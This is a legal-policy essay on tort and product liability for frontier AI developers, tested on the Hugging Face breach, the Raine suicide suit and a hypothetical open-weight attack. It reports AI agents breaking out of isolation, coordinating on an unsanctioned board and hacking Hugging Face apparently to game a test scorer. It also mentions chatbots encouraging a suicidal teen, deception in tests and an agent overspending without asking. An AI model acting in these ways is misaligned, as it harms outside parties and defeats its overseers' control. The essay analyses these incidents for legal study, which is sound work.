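# Liability for Frontier AI: Negligence, Product Liability, Strict Liability and Safe Harbours Compared

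## What a liability rule decides, and three cases to test it on

Liability is legal responsibility for harm. A liability rule decides who bears the cost of an accident or a crime, what must be proved, and how much can be recovered. Companies can anticipate these costs, so the rule also affects what they do beforehand. Legal scholars writing about artificial intelligence used to concentrate on self-driving cars and medical software. According to Ramakrishnan's 2026 law review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, American courts began only in the last few years to hear a first major batch of suits over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

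Judges and legislators can choose from five main liability designs: ordinary negligence, product liability, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, a statute specific to the most advanced AI, and safe harbours that give protection from lawsuits in return for safety work.

### Models and how they reach the world

A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. Older commercial systems used narrow models, each built for a single job. Developers first train foundation models on much of the text on the internet, then train them further to add abilities. These models can write software, answer customers, or act as agents that carry out plans over many steps. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable of these general-purpose models. Bills often define a frontier model as one trained with more than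 10²⁶ computing operations. A deployer is a person or firm that uses someone else's model in a product, service or workflow.

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Many frontier developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. The developer cannot recall the copies or monitor how people use them.

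That has uses, as Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found when investigating a break-in. The commercial models its staff tried first refused to process the attack records because the providers' guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts how the staff switched to an open-weight model on their own hardware, a switch that a criminal can also make.

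A model can also do harm during internal deployment, when its developer uses it inside the company, including in tests, without selling or releasing it.

### The parts of a tort claim

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. Each US state has its own tort law, which judges have mostly made case by case, though legislatures can change it. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, stress the breadth of tort law. Everyone owes a duty of reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk of physical harm, even if no contract connects them and no legislature has ever considered the activity.

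Whichever rule applies, a court has to decide who may sue and for which losses. The claimant is usually the person harmed, or the family of someone who has died. Bodily injury and property damage are much easier to recover for than financial loss alone (pure economic loss) or emotional distress alone. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI sales agent that malfunctions because of its developer's negligence and defrauds a customer. Under existing negligence doctrine, the customer has no claim against the developer or anyone else, because the duty of care does not extend to that kind of loss.

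A liability rule also decides what the claimant must prove. The claimant must always show harm and causation, the link between the harm and the defendant's conduct or product, and must normally show that both are more likely than not. Under negligence the claimant must also prove breach, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Causation requires more than a physical link, so a court can refuse a claim because nobody could have foreseen the injury or because a third person's crime came in between. The claimant may also lack the information needed to prove causation. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank password was stolen with a model's help may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose model it was.

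A liability rule determines who pays for a harm and how much. The developer, the deployer or the user may be liable, and a court may divide the damages among them. Compensatory damages are meant to cover the loss, while punitive damages are added to punish and deter outrageous or reckless conduct. The amounts are hard to predict. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* recounts that a San Francisco jury awarded $289 million to a groundskeeper who blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his cancer, and that appeals reduced the award to $21 million.

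Defences can reduce or defeat a claim that would otherwise succeed. A defendant may point to the claimant's own carelessness, a contract, or its compliance with regulations. Courts typically treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient for escaping liability. A 2025 California statute prevents defendants from escaping civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

### The rules in brief

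Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The jury compares what the defendant did with what a reasonable person or company would have done, drawing on statutes, industry standards and expert opinion. A developer that took reasonable care is not liable in negligence, even if the harm is severe.

Strict liability makes a defendant liable for harm they cause, even if they took reasonable care. If a neighbour's dog gets through a well-built fence and damages a car, the neighbour pays. The branch most relevant here covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, which stay highly dangerous even when done with care.

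Product liability holds makers and sellers liable for harm caused by a defective product. It is only partly strict, though people often call it strict, because some of its tests for a defect look a good deal like negligence. The mixture varies by state. Whether an AI model counts as a product is an open question in most of the country.

A safe harbour is a rule that reduces or removes liability for those who meet stated conditions, such as submitting a model to outside testing. It has to be combined with a rule that imposes liability, because protection from lawsuits helps only a company that might otherwise lose them.

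A claimant can plead more than one theory of liability. When Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026, the complaint included claims of negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

### Why paying for harm changes behaviour

Liability is meant both to compensate people for harm and to push companies to invest in safety. Hyperdimensional, which criticises how the second idea turned out, traces it in America to a group of mid-twentieth-century judges and scholars, including Roger Traynor and Guido Calabresi.

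A developer spends *x* on care: testing, monitoring, security. Harm of size *H* occurs with probability *p*(*x*), which falls as spending rises. The total cost to society is the money spent on care plus the expected harm:

*x* + *p*(*x*)*H*

The best level of care is the one that makes this sum as small as possible. Suppose the harm would be $100 million and the developer has four options, with all costs in millions of dollars:

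| Spent on care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost if it pays for half the harm | Developer's cost if it pays for none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 6% | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3% | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 2% | 2 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

Society does best when the developer spends $3 million. Spending $6 million would make harm rarer, but the extra $3 million would prevent only $1 million of expected harm. A developer that never pays for harm minimises its cost, shown in the final column, by spending nothing. If it must pay the whole $100 million whenever harm occurs, its expected cost is the same as society's, so it picks $3 million without anyone having to tell it what good care consists of. Liability is attractive as a policy because it leaves this calculation to the developer, who knows most about the model.

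A developer that expects to pay for half the harm spends $1 million on care, and the total cost to society rises from $6 million to $7 million. More generally, a developer that expects to pay a fraction *q* of the harm spends until the last dollar of care reduces its expected payments by one dollar, which is where −*p*′(*x*)*qH* = 1. The total cost to society is lowest at the higher level of spending where −*p*′(*x*)*H* = 1. The smaller *q* is, the less the developer spends.

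So the result depends on three assumptions, and AI strains all of them. The first is that every victim sues for every kind of loss and wins. Each obstacle in a tort claim, from the limits on economic loss to the thief's untraceable software, pushes *q* below one. The second is that the developer pays in full. No court can collect more than the company has, so once the harm exceeds the company's assets, a larger catastrophe costs the developer nothing extra. The third is that the developer knows *p*(*x*). For a new model, it learns this largely by testing, and Ramakrishnan worries that the prospect of being sued discourages developers from finding out.

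The formula also leaves out benefits. If a model helps thousands of hospitals but its developer captures little of that value, making the developer pay for every harm might lead it to release less than is best for society. How much weight to give this is one of the main disagreements between supporters of negligence and strict liability.

### The Hugging Face case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model for internal use only, running under reduced safeguards because the company wanted to see what it could do. No human directed the attack. Nobody had bought the model, and Hugging Face had no part in the test.

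OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spend six days on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, were communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

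Nobody was physically hurt. The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts. It had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists. These are mostly economic losses, and its disclosure gives no figure for them. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to help the Hugging Face community build cyber defences, but that figure is not an estimate of damages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents also got into systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account at another service.

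Anyone arguing about reasonable care would start with what OpenAI knew. One of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI also says that its system for monitoring models' reasoning was not running on these tests, and that the version it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. METR did not check OpenAI's report or examine how the company handled the incident, so this account is OpenAI's own, but it is believable because most of it counts against the company.

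Hugging Face, the victim, has not sued. Asked whether it would, Delangue said "We don't want to" and described a startup of about 200 people without the legal resources or the will to do so, in an interview quoted in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* (Novak, 2026). A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued OpenAI in late September, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the nonprofit wants a court order to prevent a repeat and that OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

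California followed on 16 November with claims of unfair competition and public nuisance. The state is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and the return of money that people and organisations lost (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Because none of this is a damages claim by Hugging Face, testing liability rules on the incident means imagining the suit that Delangue did not want to bring.

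### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court that August. They allege that the chatbot encouraged him, discussed methods with him and drew him away from people who might have helped. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It says that the chatbot urged him more than a hundred times to seek help, and that he broke the terms of use. The parties also dispute how OpenAI tested the model before release.

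Here the injured person was a user of a consumer service, and the loss is a death, which tort law readily recognises. Proof is harder, because a suicide rarely has a single cause and the family has to connect this one to engineers' choices about how a model should respond. Ramakrishnan cites the complaint beside a hypothetical chatbot that actively encourages a minor to kill himself, and expects that a family could usually find enough evidence of carelessness behind such egregious behaviour to reach a jury. The cost of finding that evidence may still lower their settlement or deter them from suing.

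### The open-weight case

The last case is invented. A frontier developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download for free. Months later, a criminal downloads them, trains away the model's safeguards and uses it in an attack that kills 200 people and does $5 billion of damage. The developer has never dealt with the victims or the criminal.

Van der Merwe and colleagues described a smaller version of this case in 2024, in which a bad actor uses a poorly safeguarded model to create a computer worm. They stipulated that the company had not evaluated the model carefully, and that the bad actor would have failed without the model or if it had had reasonable safeguards. The case here leaves those points open. The developer may have tested thoroughly or hardly at all, and the criminal might have succeeded with another model. The case does assume that investigators can tell which model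 the criminal used. At an assumed award of $10 million per death, the claims would total $7 billion. The criminal cannot pay that, so the developer is the only defendant worth suing.

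## Negligence: the rule that applies when no statute does

Ramakrishnan notes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to frontier developers under existing American law. Some officials in Washington like it because no legislature has to act first. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and David Sacks, who used to be the White House's AI czar, would both rather rely on the liability law already in place than write new rules. Judges have so far given little guidance on how careful a developer must be.

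A claimant must show that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a kind of damage that courts compensate.

### Duty, and harm that someone else commits

The general duty to take care not to cause physical harm has exceptions. Judges, rather than juries, decide whether a duty exists, and they sometimes refuse to recognise one on policy grounds. Car dealers need not check that buyers hold a driving licence, even though some buyers will foreseeably drive badly. But the Florida Supreme Court held in 2008 that anyone who keeps anthrax must guard against a thief using it to kill.

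Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to disagree about whether a developer is liable when a criminal misuses a model with dangerous capabilities, as they already disagree about gun makers' liability for mass shootings. Courts increasingly hold that a criminal's intervention frees the defendant only if it was unforeseeable. Developers would struggle to argue that misuse was unforeseeable, because many have publicly warned about it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law requiring large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, even defines catastrophic risk to include a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. But judges have leeway in deciding what is foreseeable, and they sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair.

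A developer can also argue that it foresaw trouble in general but could not have foreseen this particular failure. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) accepts the usual answer that foreseeing the class of failure is enough to create a duty. Yao finds it harder to divide fault between the developer and a user who gave the agent loose instructions.

### What counts as reasonable care

In 1947 Judge Learned Hand expressed the test of reasonable care as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

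*B* < *PL*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of the loss. Take the developer from the earlier table. If it spends $1 million on care, another $2 million would reduce the expected harm by $3 million, so stopping at $1 million is negligent. Stopping at $3 million is not, because the next step would cost more than the harm it prevents.

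Nobody will have figures like these for a real model, so lawyers argue from other evidence. Courts treat a failure to follow the industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. Following them helps a defendant but does not guarantee a win. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners responsible for having no working radios, although tug companies had no general custom of fitting them. This limit on custom as a defence matters for frontier AI, where a handful of companies set the custom by watching one another.

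Published safety frameworks give claimants firmer evidence, though a vague framework helps much less. If a developer has written that it will halt a test when a model reaches the open internet, and then lets the test run, the claimant can cite that commitment against it. If the defendant has broken a statute meant to protect people like the claimant, a court may go further and treat the violation as conclusive evidence of negligence.

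Some scholars want courts to look at how the developer built the system. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose treating an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of its makers' care. Yao would ask whether the developer built an agent that checks its constraints, is open about uncertainty, confirms important steps with the user and keeps logs. In one of Yao's examples, a user wanted a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos, and while he slept his agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). A developer meeting Yao's standard would have made the agent ask first. The standard suits agents that work for users, but it is less useful for a laboratory test in which nobody is there to ask.

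### The case for negligence as the main rule

Ramakrishnan defends negligence, partly because it covers so much, though most scholars of AI liability have wanted to replace it with something stricter. Product liability requires someone to sell or distribute a product, while negligence requires only careless conduct that foreseeably puts people at risk. A developer can be careless without selling anything. For example, an employee might steal poorly guarded weights, or a foreign adversary might intercept them on the way to a government laboratory. A company might use an unreleased model as its own sales agent, and the model might encourage a stranger's delusions until he attacks his brother. Negligence can also cover a developer that gives its weights away with no commercial motive.

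Ramakrishnan's other main argument is that negligence takes account of benefits to third parties. Suppose a user asks which doses of a common medicine are safe. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused the answer would train its model to refuse far too often, even though most people who ask have good reasons. Under negligence, the developer pays only if its decision to let the model answer was unjustified, and a court can count the people the answer helped. The same reasoning applies to releasing a model that is good at finding software flaws, since the release may help defenders more than attackers. He also thinks negligence gives better incentives than strict liability when the harm would bankrupt the developer.

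He admits that trials are expensive and juries make mistakes, so even negligence will discourage some useful capabilities. He answers that judges can dismiss weak claims early, for instance by ruling that no duty exists. This is an advantage over a rule that ignores fault. But a no-duty ruling covers a whole category of cases, so it also bars claims by victims of careless developers, and it may come before anyone has seen the company's documents. How well negligence balances benefits against harms therefore depends on how judges use this power, and they have hardly begun to use it in cases about frontier models.

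### Losses that nobody has a duty to prevent

Ramakrishnan concedes two gaps, the first of which he calls the remedial black-hole problem. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money relying on an audit report that accountants had carelessly prepared, and New York's highest court refused to make the accountants pay. They had no special relationship with the lender, so they owed no duty to protect it from purely economic loss. The same rule would bar a claim by the customer whom the AI sales agent defrauded. Ramakrishnan compares the agent's developer to the owner of an escaped parrot that seems to give stock tips. A listener who loses money on the tips has no claim against the owner, however foreseeable the loss. Recovering for emotional harm is nearly as hard. A child who suffers severe distress because a chatbot drew them into sexualised conversation probably has no negligence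 claim under current doctrine.

A general duty to avoid causing such losses would reach too far. A duty to avoid causing distress, for example, might let some users sue OpenAI for the grief they felt when it withdrew its GPT-4o model. Ramakrishnan instead proposes a duty to take care not to create and release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it. Fraud is the clearest example. The claimant would still have to prove that the developer was careless.

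He gives three reasons for the new duty. Developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and those promises may have reduced the pressure for regulation. Judges have created new torts before, including those protecting privacy, when the law no longer matched ordinary moral views. And because the developer made the agent, it is more closely connected to the agent's wrong than an employer is to the wrong of a dishonest employee.

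Ramakrishnan's best precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a negligent-supervision claim for purely economic loss against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. But the court stressed that the bank knew or should have known about this employee's past behaviour. A developer may know only that models like its own sometimes deceive people in tests. Ramakrishnan thinks this makes fraud foreseeable, and he is probably right about a model whose own tests showed deception. For other models, a judge would have to go further than the New York court did.

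### Proving breach

The second gap is that it is hard to prove the developer was careless. The evidence is inside the company, and a claimant needs experts to interpret it. Many independent evaluators used to work at the frontier companies, may still own shares in them, and rely on them for access to models. These obstacles add to the legal costs that can reduce a settlement even when the claim is strong.

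Ramakrishnan would borrow from *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer negligence from an accident of a kind that ordinarily happens because someone was careless. Under his "behavioural malfunction" doctrine, a claimant who showed that the model had clearly malfunctioned could get the case to a jury with no other evidence of breach. He suggests that a court could test for a malfunction by asking whether the behaviour would have been a crime or intentional tort if a human had done it, whether it violated clear safety expectations, or whether it went against the developer's own specific intentions. The jury could still find for the developer. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it took reasonable care.

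One objection is that claimants who can win on a transcript alone have less reason to investigate how the company tested its model. Such investigations have exposed dangerous products and helped start car recalls. Ramakrishnan replies that it is unfair to make someone with a good claim pay for inquiries that benefit the public. Claimants also still have a reason to investigate, because proof of egregious conduct can bring punitive damages. Adam Raine's parents, for example, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a day before Google.

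The inference is weaker than he suggests. It works for a falling barrel or a sponge left inside a patient because people know that careful warehouses and surgeons rarely have such accidents. Nobody has comparable knowledge about frontier models. A chatbot that holds billions of conversations may behave terribly in a few of them even after excellent testing. This is a minor problem for the milder version of the doctrine, since the developer can explain its testing to the jury, but it is a better reason to hesitate over the stronger version.

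### Proving that care would have helped

A claimant who proves carelessness must also show that it caused the injury. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who favours strict liability, argues that this requirement will defeat many claims. Suppose a developer negligently skips a round of safety tests and its model then gives someone dangerous advice. The claimant must show that the tests would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back. This may be impossible, since nobody can trace the advice through the model's inner workings.

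The table of costs gives a sense of how much this matters. Spending $3 million rather than $1 million on care lowers the chance of harm from 6% to 3%. If the extra care never causes harm of its own, then in half of the cases where the $1 million developer does harm, the extra spending would have prevented it. In general the share is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) / *p*₁

where *p*₁ is the chance of harm with the careless level of spending and *p*₂ the chance with reasonable care. A claimant who must show that causation is more likely than not needs a share above one half. Here it is exactly one half, so she loses, and the developer can spend $1 million knowing that it is negligent and will never pay. A developer that spends nothing would still lose in court, because reasonable care would have prevented 70% of the harm. Weil's objection is thus strongest against a developer that took some care but too little.

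Ramakrishnan replies that courts have met this difficulty before and relaxed the rules. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, many courts apply a heeding presumption, which lets the claimant reach the jury on weak evidence that she would have followed a proper warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital gave a patient twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain type of accident, and that type of accident happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. Under that rule, the developer that spent $1 million might well have to pay, which would make spending $3 million the cheaper choice.

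How far this carries over depends on which precaution was missing. It fits well when a developer switches off a monitor meant to catch break-ins and its model then breaks into something. It is harder to apply when the developer skipped a round of general testing. The heeding presumption covers only what a person would have done with a warning, but here the jury would have to assume that the tests would have found the flaw, that the company would have acted and that its fix would have worked. The reasoning in *Zuchowicz* is weaker still when a criminal could have used another company's model, because the harm then has a ready alternative explanation.

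Judges also tend to relax proof of causation when a claimant has shown that the defendant was seriously careless. This creates some tension between Ramakrishnan's proposals. A claimant who relies on the malfunction inference doesn't have to look for evidence of breach, but she may then lack the evidence that would persuade a judge to be lenient about causation.

### California's autonomy law and its suit against OpenAI

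California's AB 316 applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system. It bars them only from using the AI's autonomy as a defence in its own right, so the claimant must still prove duty, breach and causation. Yao points out that the law also does not settle how to divide responsibility between developer and user. The statute's practical effect may be small, because Ramakrishnan looked for cases in which a developer had answered a claim about a misaligned model by saying the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers had all said instead that they took reasonable precautions.

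California's suit over the Hugging Face attack, filed in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, makes two claims other than negligence. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The second claim is public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. Neither claim depends on whether Hugging Face could recover its own losses.

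California wants repayments, profits and court orders, plus the $2,500 penalty from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted each person the company misled. The court orders probably matter more because they could change how OpenAI runs its tests.

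The case is at its earliest stage and California has yet to prove its allegations, but both sides have already made arguments that would matter in a negligence suit. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", as Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, Boone reports. That reply might show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but it would also help show that the company could foresee the danger.

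### The three cases under negligence

If Hugging Face sued for negligence, the warnings that OpenAI received in May and June would be unusually good evidence of breach of duty. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues described a similar accident, in which a model writes a computer worm during testing and the worm escapes, as an example of likely liability. OpenAI's statement that its later monitoring would have raised an alert before the security breach is also evidence on causation. OpenAI could reply that an alert does not stop an attack, but that argument would be awkward to make because its staff ignored the June alert.

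The weakest part of Hugging Face's claim is damage. Ramakrishnan describes a model that repeatedly gets into someone's database without destroying anything, forcing the owner to spend heavily on investigation and protection. He concludes that the owner currently can't recover anything in tort. Hugging Face could argue that having to rebuild machines is property damage, and a court might agree about those costs. For Hugging Face to recover the rest, a judge would probably have to adopt Ramakrishnan's new duty, drawing on the federal law against computer hacking, and apply it to a model that OpenAI never released.

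The Raine family has no such trouble, since the loss is a death. OpenAI has responded on breach that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for users' mental health. Under a malfunction doctrine, the family's case would survive a motion to dismiss for lack of proof of breach if they could show that the chatbot encouraged their son. Causation is more doubtful. OpenAI says that he was already mentally ill, and the family would need to persuade a jury that a safer model would have prevented his death. A similar suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, survived a motion to dismiss in Florida in 2025, but the parties agreed to settle, so there was no verdict on what reasonable care requires of a chatbot's developer.

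The victims of the open-weight attack would first have to persuade a judge that the developer had a duty to guard against a stranger's crime. The anthrax decision supports that argument, though the gun cases weaken it. They would then have to choose carefully which precaution to say the developer should have taken. Better safeguards in the model might have made no difference, because the criminal removed the safeguards by further training. The stronger argument is that publishing the weights was itself careless, or that the developer should have given defenders access first. The developer would point to everyone who benefited from the release, and it might well win if it had tested thoroughly.

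If the developer had hardly tested the model at all, breach would be easier to prove, but the victims would still have to address the possibility that the criminal would have used another model. If the jury thought that at least as likely as not, and the judge declined to relax the ordinary causation rule, the victims would recover nothing from the developer, even if everyone agreed it had been careless.

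## Product liability in the United States

A product liability claimant must show that the developer sold something defective, and can in principle win even if the engineers did everything right. The kind of defect determines how much easier this is than proving carelessness.

### Kinds of defect

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a hairline crack in one bottle from a batch. The claimant has to prove only that the bottle differed from its specification and injured her. Liability is strict, because even excellent quality control is no defence.

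A product has a warning defect if it lacks adequate instructions about a risk. Courts usually ask whether the maker should have foreseen the risk and whether a reasonable maker would have warned people about it. This test is nearly the same as the one for negligence.

A design defect is a danger present in every unit of a product, and courts use two main tests to identify one. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a reasonably foreseeable way. The jury does not have to consider how careful the maker was. Ramakrishnan thinks that in practice this test, like the rule on manufacturing defects, mostly covers accidents where a jury would infer negligence anyway.

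Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. In many states the claimant must also prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, meaning a safer version that the maker could have adopted at acceptable cost. This is Learned Hand's inequality again, with *B* as the expense of the alternative plus any loss of usefulness, so the jury is in effect judging the company's conduct.

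California uses both tests, and its version of risk-utility helps claimants. Under the state's standard jury instruction, a claimant who shows that the design was a substantial factor in her injury wins unless the defendant proves that its benefits outweigh its risks. It makes sense to put this burden on the defendant, which has the documents.

Manufacturing-defect claims against AI developers will be rare, because every copy of a model's weights is the same. If a model tends to violate its developer's published specification, a court would probably treat that as a design defect, since every copy would share the tendency. A claimant might still argue that it is a manufacturing defect, like a crack in a bottle.

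### Proving that a chatbot could have been safer

Suppose a chatbot refuses a distressed teenager's dangerous request at the start of a conversation but complies three hours later. A reasonable alternative design might add a classifier, a second model that checks the whole conversation for signs of danger. If it finds any, it stops the chatbot from continuing on that subject and offers a crisis line.

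The claimant's expert would first have to show that the classifier was feasible when the teenager was using the chatbot. Competitors' products, published research or the developer's own shelved prototypes could be evidence. The expert would then have to show that the classifier made the chatbot safer without making it much less useful. The expert can test this by replaying old conversations through both designs, whereas an expert on car design might have to build a prototype and crash it.

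Suppose the expert replays 1,000 conversations with users in crisis. The original chatbot gives a dangerous reply in 80 of them and the alternative in 20. The expert also replays 100,000 ordinary conversations, including some with nurses asking about overdoses and novelists researching a death. The original needlessly interrupts 50 of these and the alternative 450. The alternative therefore avoids three-quarters of the dangerous replies but needlessly interrupts 400 more ordinary conversations in every 100,000. A jury could well find that trade-off reasonable. Because three-quarters is more than half, the result also helps the claimant with causation, though she must still connect the replies to the death.

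Replay is imperfect because a real user would have answered the safer chatbot differently. It also requires the old model and the logs, so the claimant depends on the developer having kept them and on obtaining them through discovery.

National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) raises the more basic concern that design-defect analysis may not suit language models, because nobody can trace an answer to a particular piece of programming. The replay test avoids much of this problem, because the expert only needs to know that a different design would have produced a different answer, not why the model answered as it did.

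Ramakrishnan's version of the doubt is harder to answer. He accepts that a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, is plausibly part of the model's design. If the prompt told the model to please its users, a claimant can propose a better prompt. But training finds a model's weights by automated trial and error, and the claimant's real complaint may be that the developer did too little testing to discover a hidden tendency. Asking jurors to estimate the cost of "an alternative design" is then an indirect way of asking how much testing was reasonable.

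### Is a model a product or a service?

A claimant can rely on product liability only if the model counts as a product. Product liability developed for tangible goods, and service providers are normally liable only for negligence. Courts have also been reluctant to treat ideas and words as products. A federal appeals court, for instance, refused to extend strict liability to the words and pictures in Dungeons & Dragons books. A chatbot may therefore be hard to classify as a product, because it reaches its users over the internet and the harmful part is usually text.

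The leading decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia alleged that the company did not confirm users' ages, gave the characters human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent content. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

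Her distinction works well for a missing age check. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that flatters its users, because the way a language model talks is both its design and its content.

The decision has limited weight because it came from one trial judge applying Florida law, who had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and no appeals court reviewed it. The court denied a request to certify the ruling for an early appeal (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed "in principle" to settle Garcia's case and several others (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court then dismissed her case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or ask to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI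 agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

Courts have disagreed on whether other software is a product. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app was one. In 2023 a federal judge in California allowed product liability claims over certain features of social media platforms, while a California state judge held that the platforms were not products. The state judge let the negligence claims continue, and in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. So a claimant whose product liability claim fails may still win a negligence claim over the same design.

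The next important ruling may come from the Superior Court of California in San Francisco, where a February 2026 order in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together twelve cases against OpenAI, including the Raine suit. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe four more that private claimants filed in October and that their lawyers expect to join the group. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, and if the court agrees, the strict liability claims will probably fail.

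No ruling reported so far in 2026 decides the point. In April a federal judge allowed a suit to proceed alongside a state case over the death of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after using ChatGPT. But Courthouse News reports that the judge was deciding only whether the federal court should wait for the state court.

### Should models count as products?

Ramakrishnan describes Catherine Sharkey as probably the most prominent defender of product liability for AI. Sharkey argues that a claimant can support a product claim by citing a developer's choices about cleaning its training data or testing its model, so product liability can still take the developer's conduct into account. Courts' older reasons for strict product liability also apply fairly well to AI. In a 2021 case against Amazon, California judges explained that a seller may be able to make a product safer,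 may be the only company the injured person can reach, and can spread the cost of compensation. The first reason certainly applies to frontier developers, who can make their models safer.

Sharkey and Kenneth Abraham have also proposed dividing AI liability by type of harm. Such an approach could reserve product liability for the claims it suits. A claim over a teenager's death after using a consumer chatbot is much more like an ordinary product case than a claim over a break-in by a model that nobody sold is.

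Ramakrishnan is open to a narrow form of strict product liability for egregious AI behaviour, such as validating a user's obviously psychotic delusions. His main objection, which follows from his case for negligence, is that product liability covers only sales and other commercial distribution, so it misses thefts and internal uses. It also misses a developer that considers a model too dangerous to release but gives a copy to an outside tester without checking whether the tester is trustworthy. Publishing weights is a borderline case. A company that gives a model away to promote its other business may count as a commercial distributor, but a developer with no such motive almost certainly does not.

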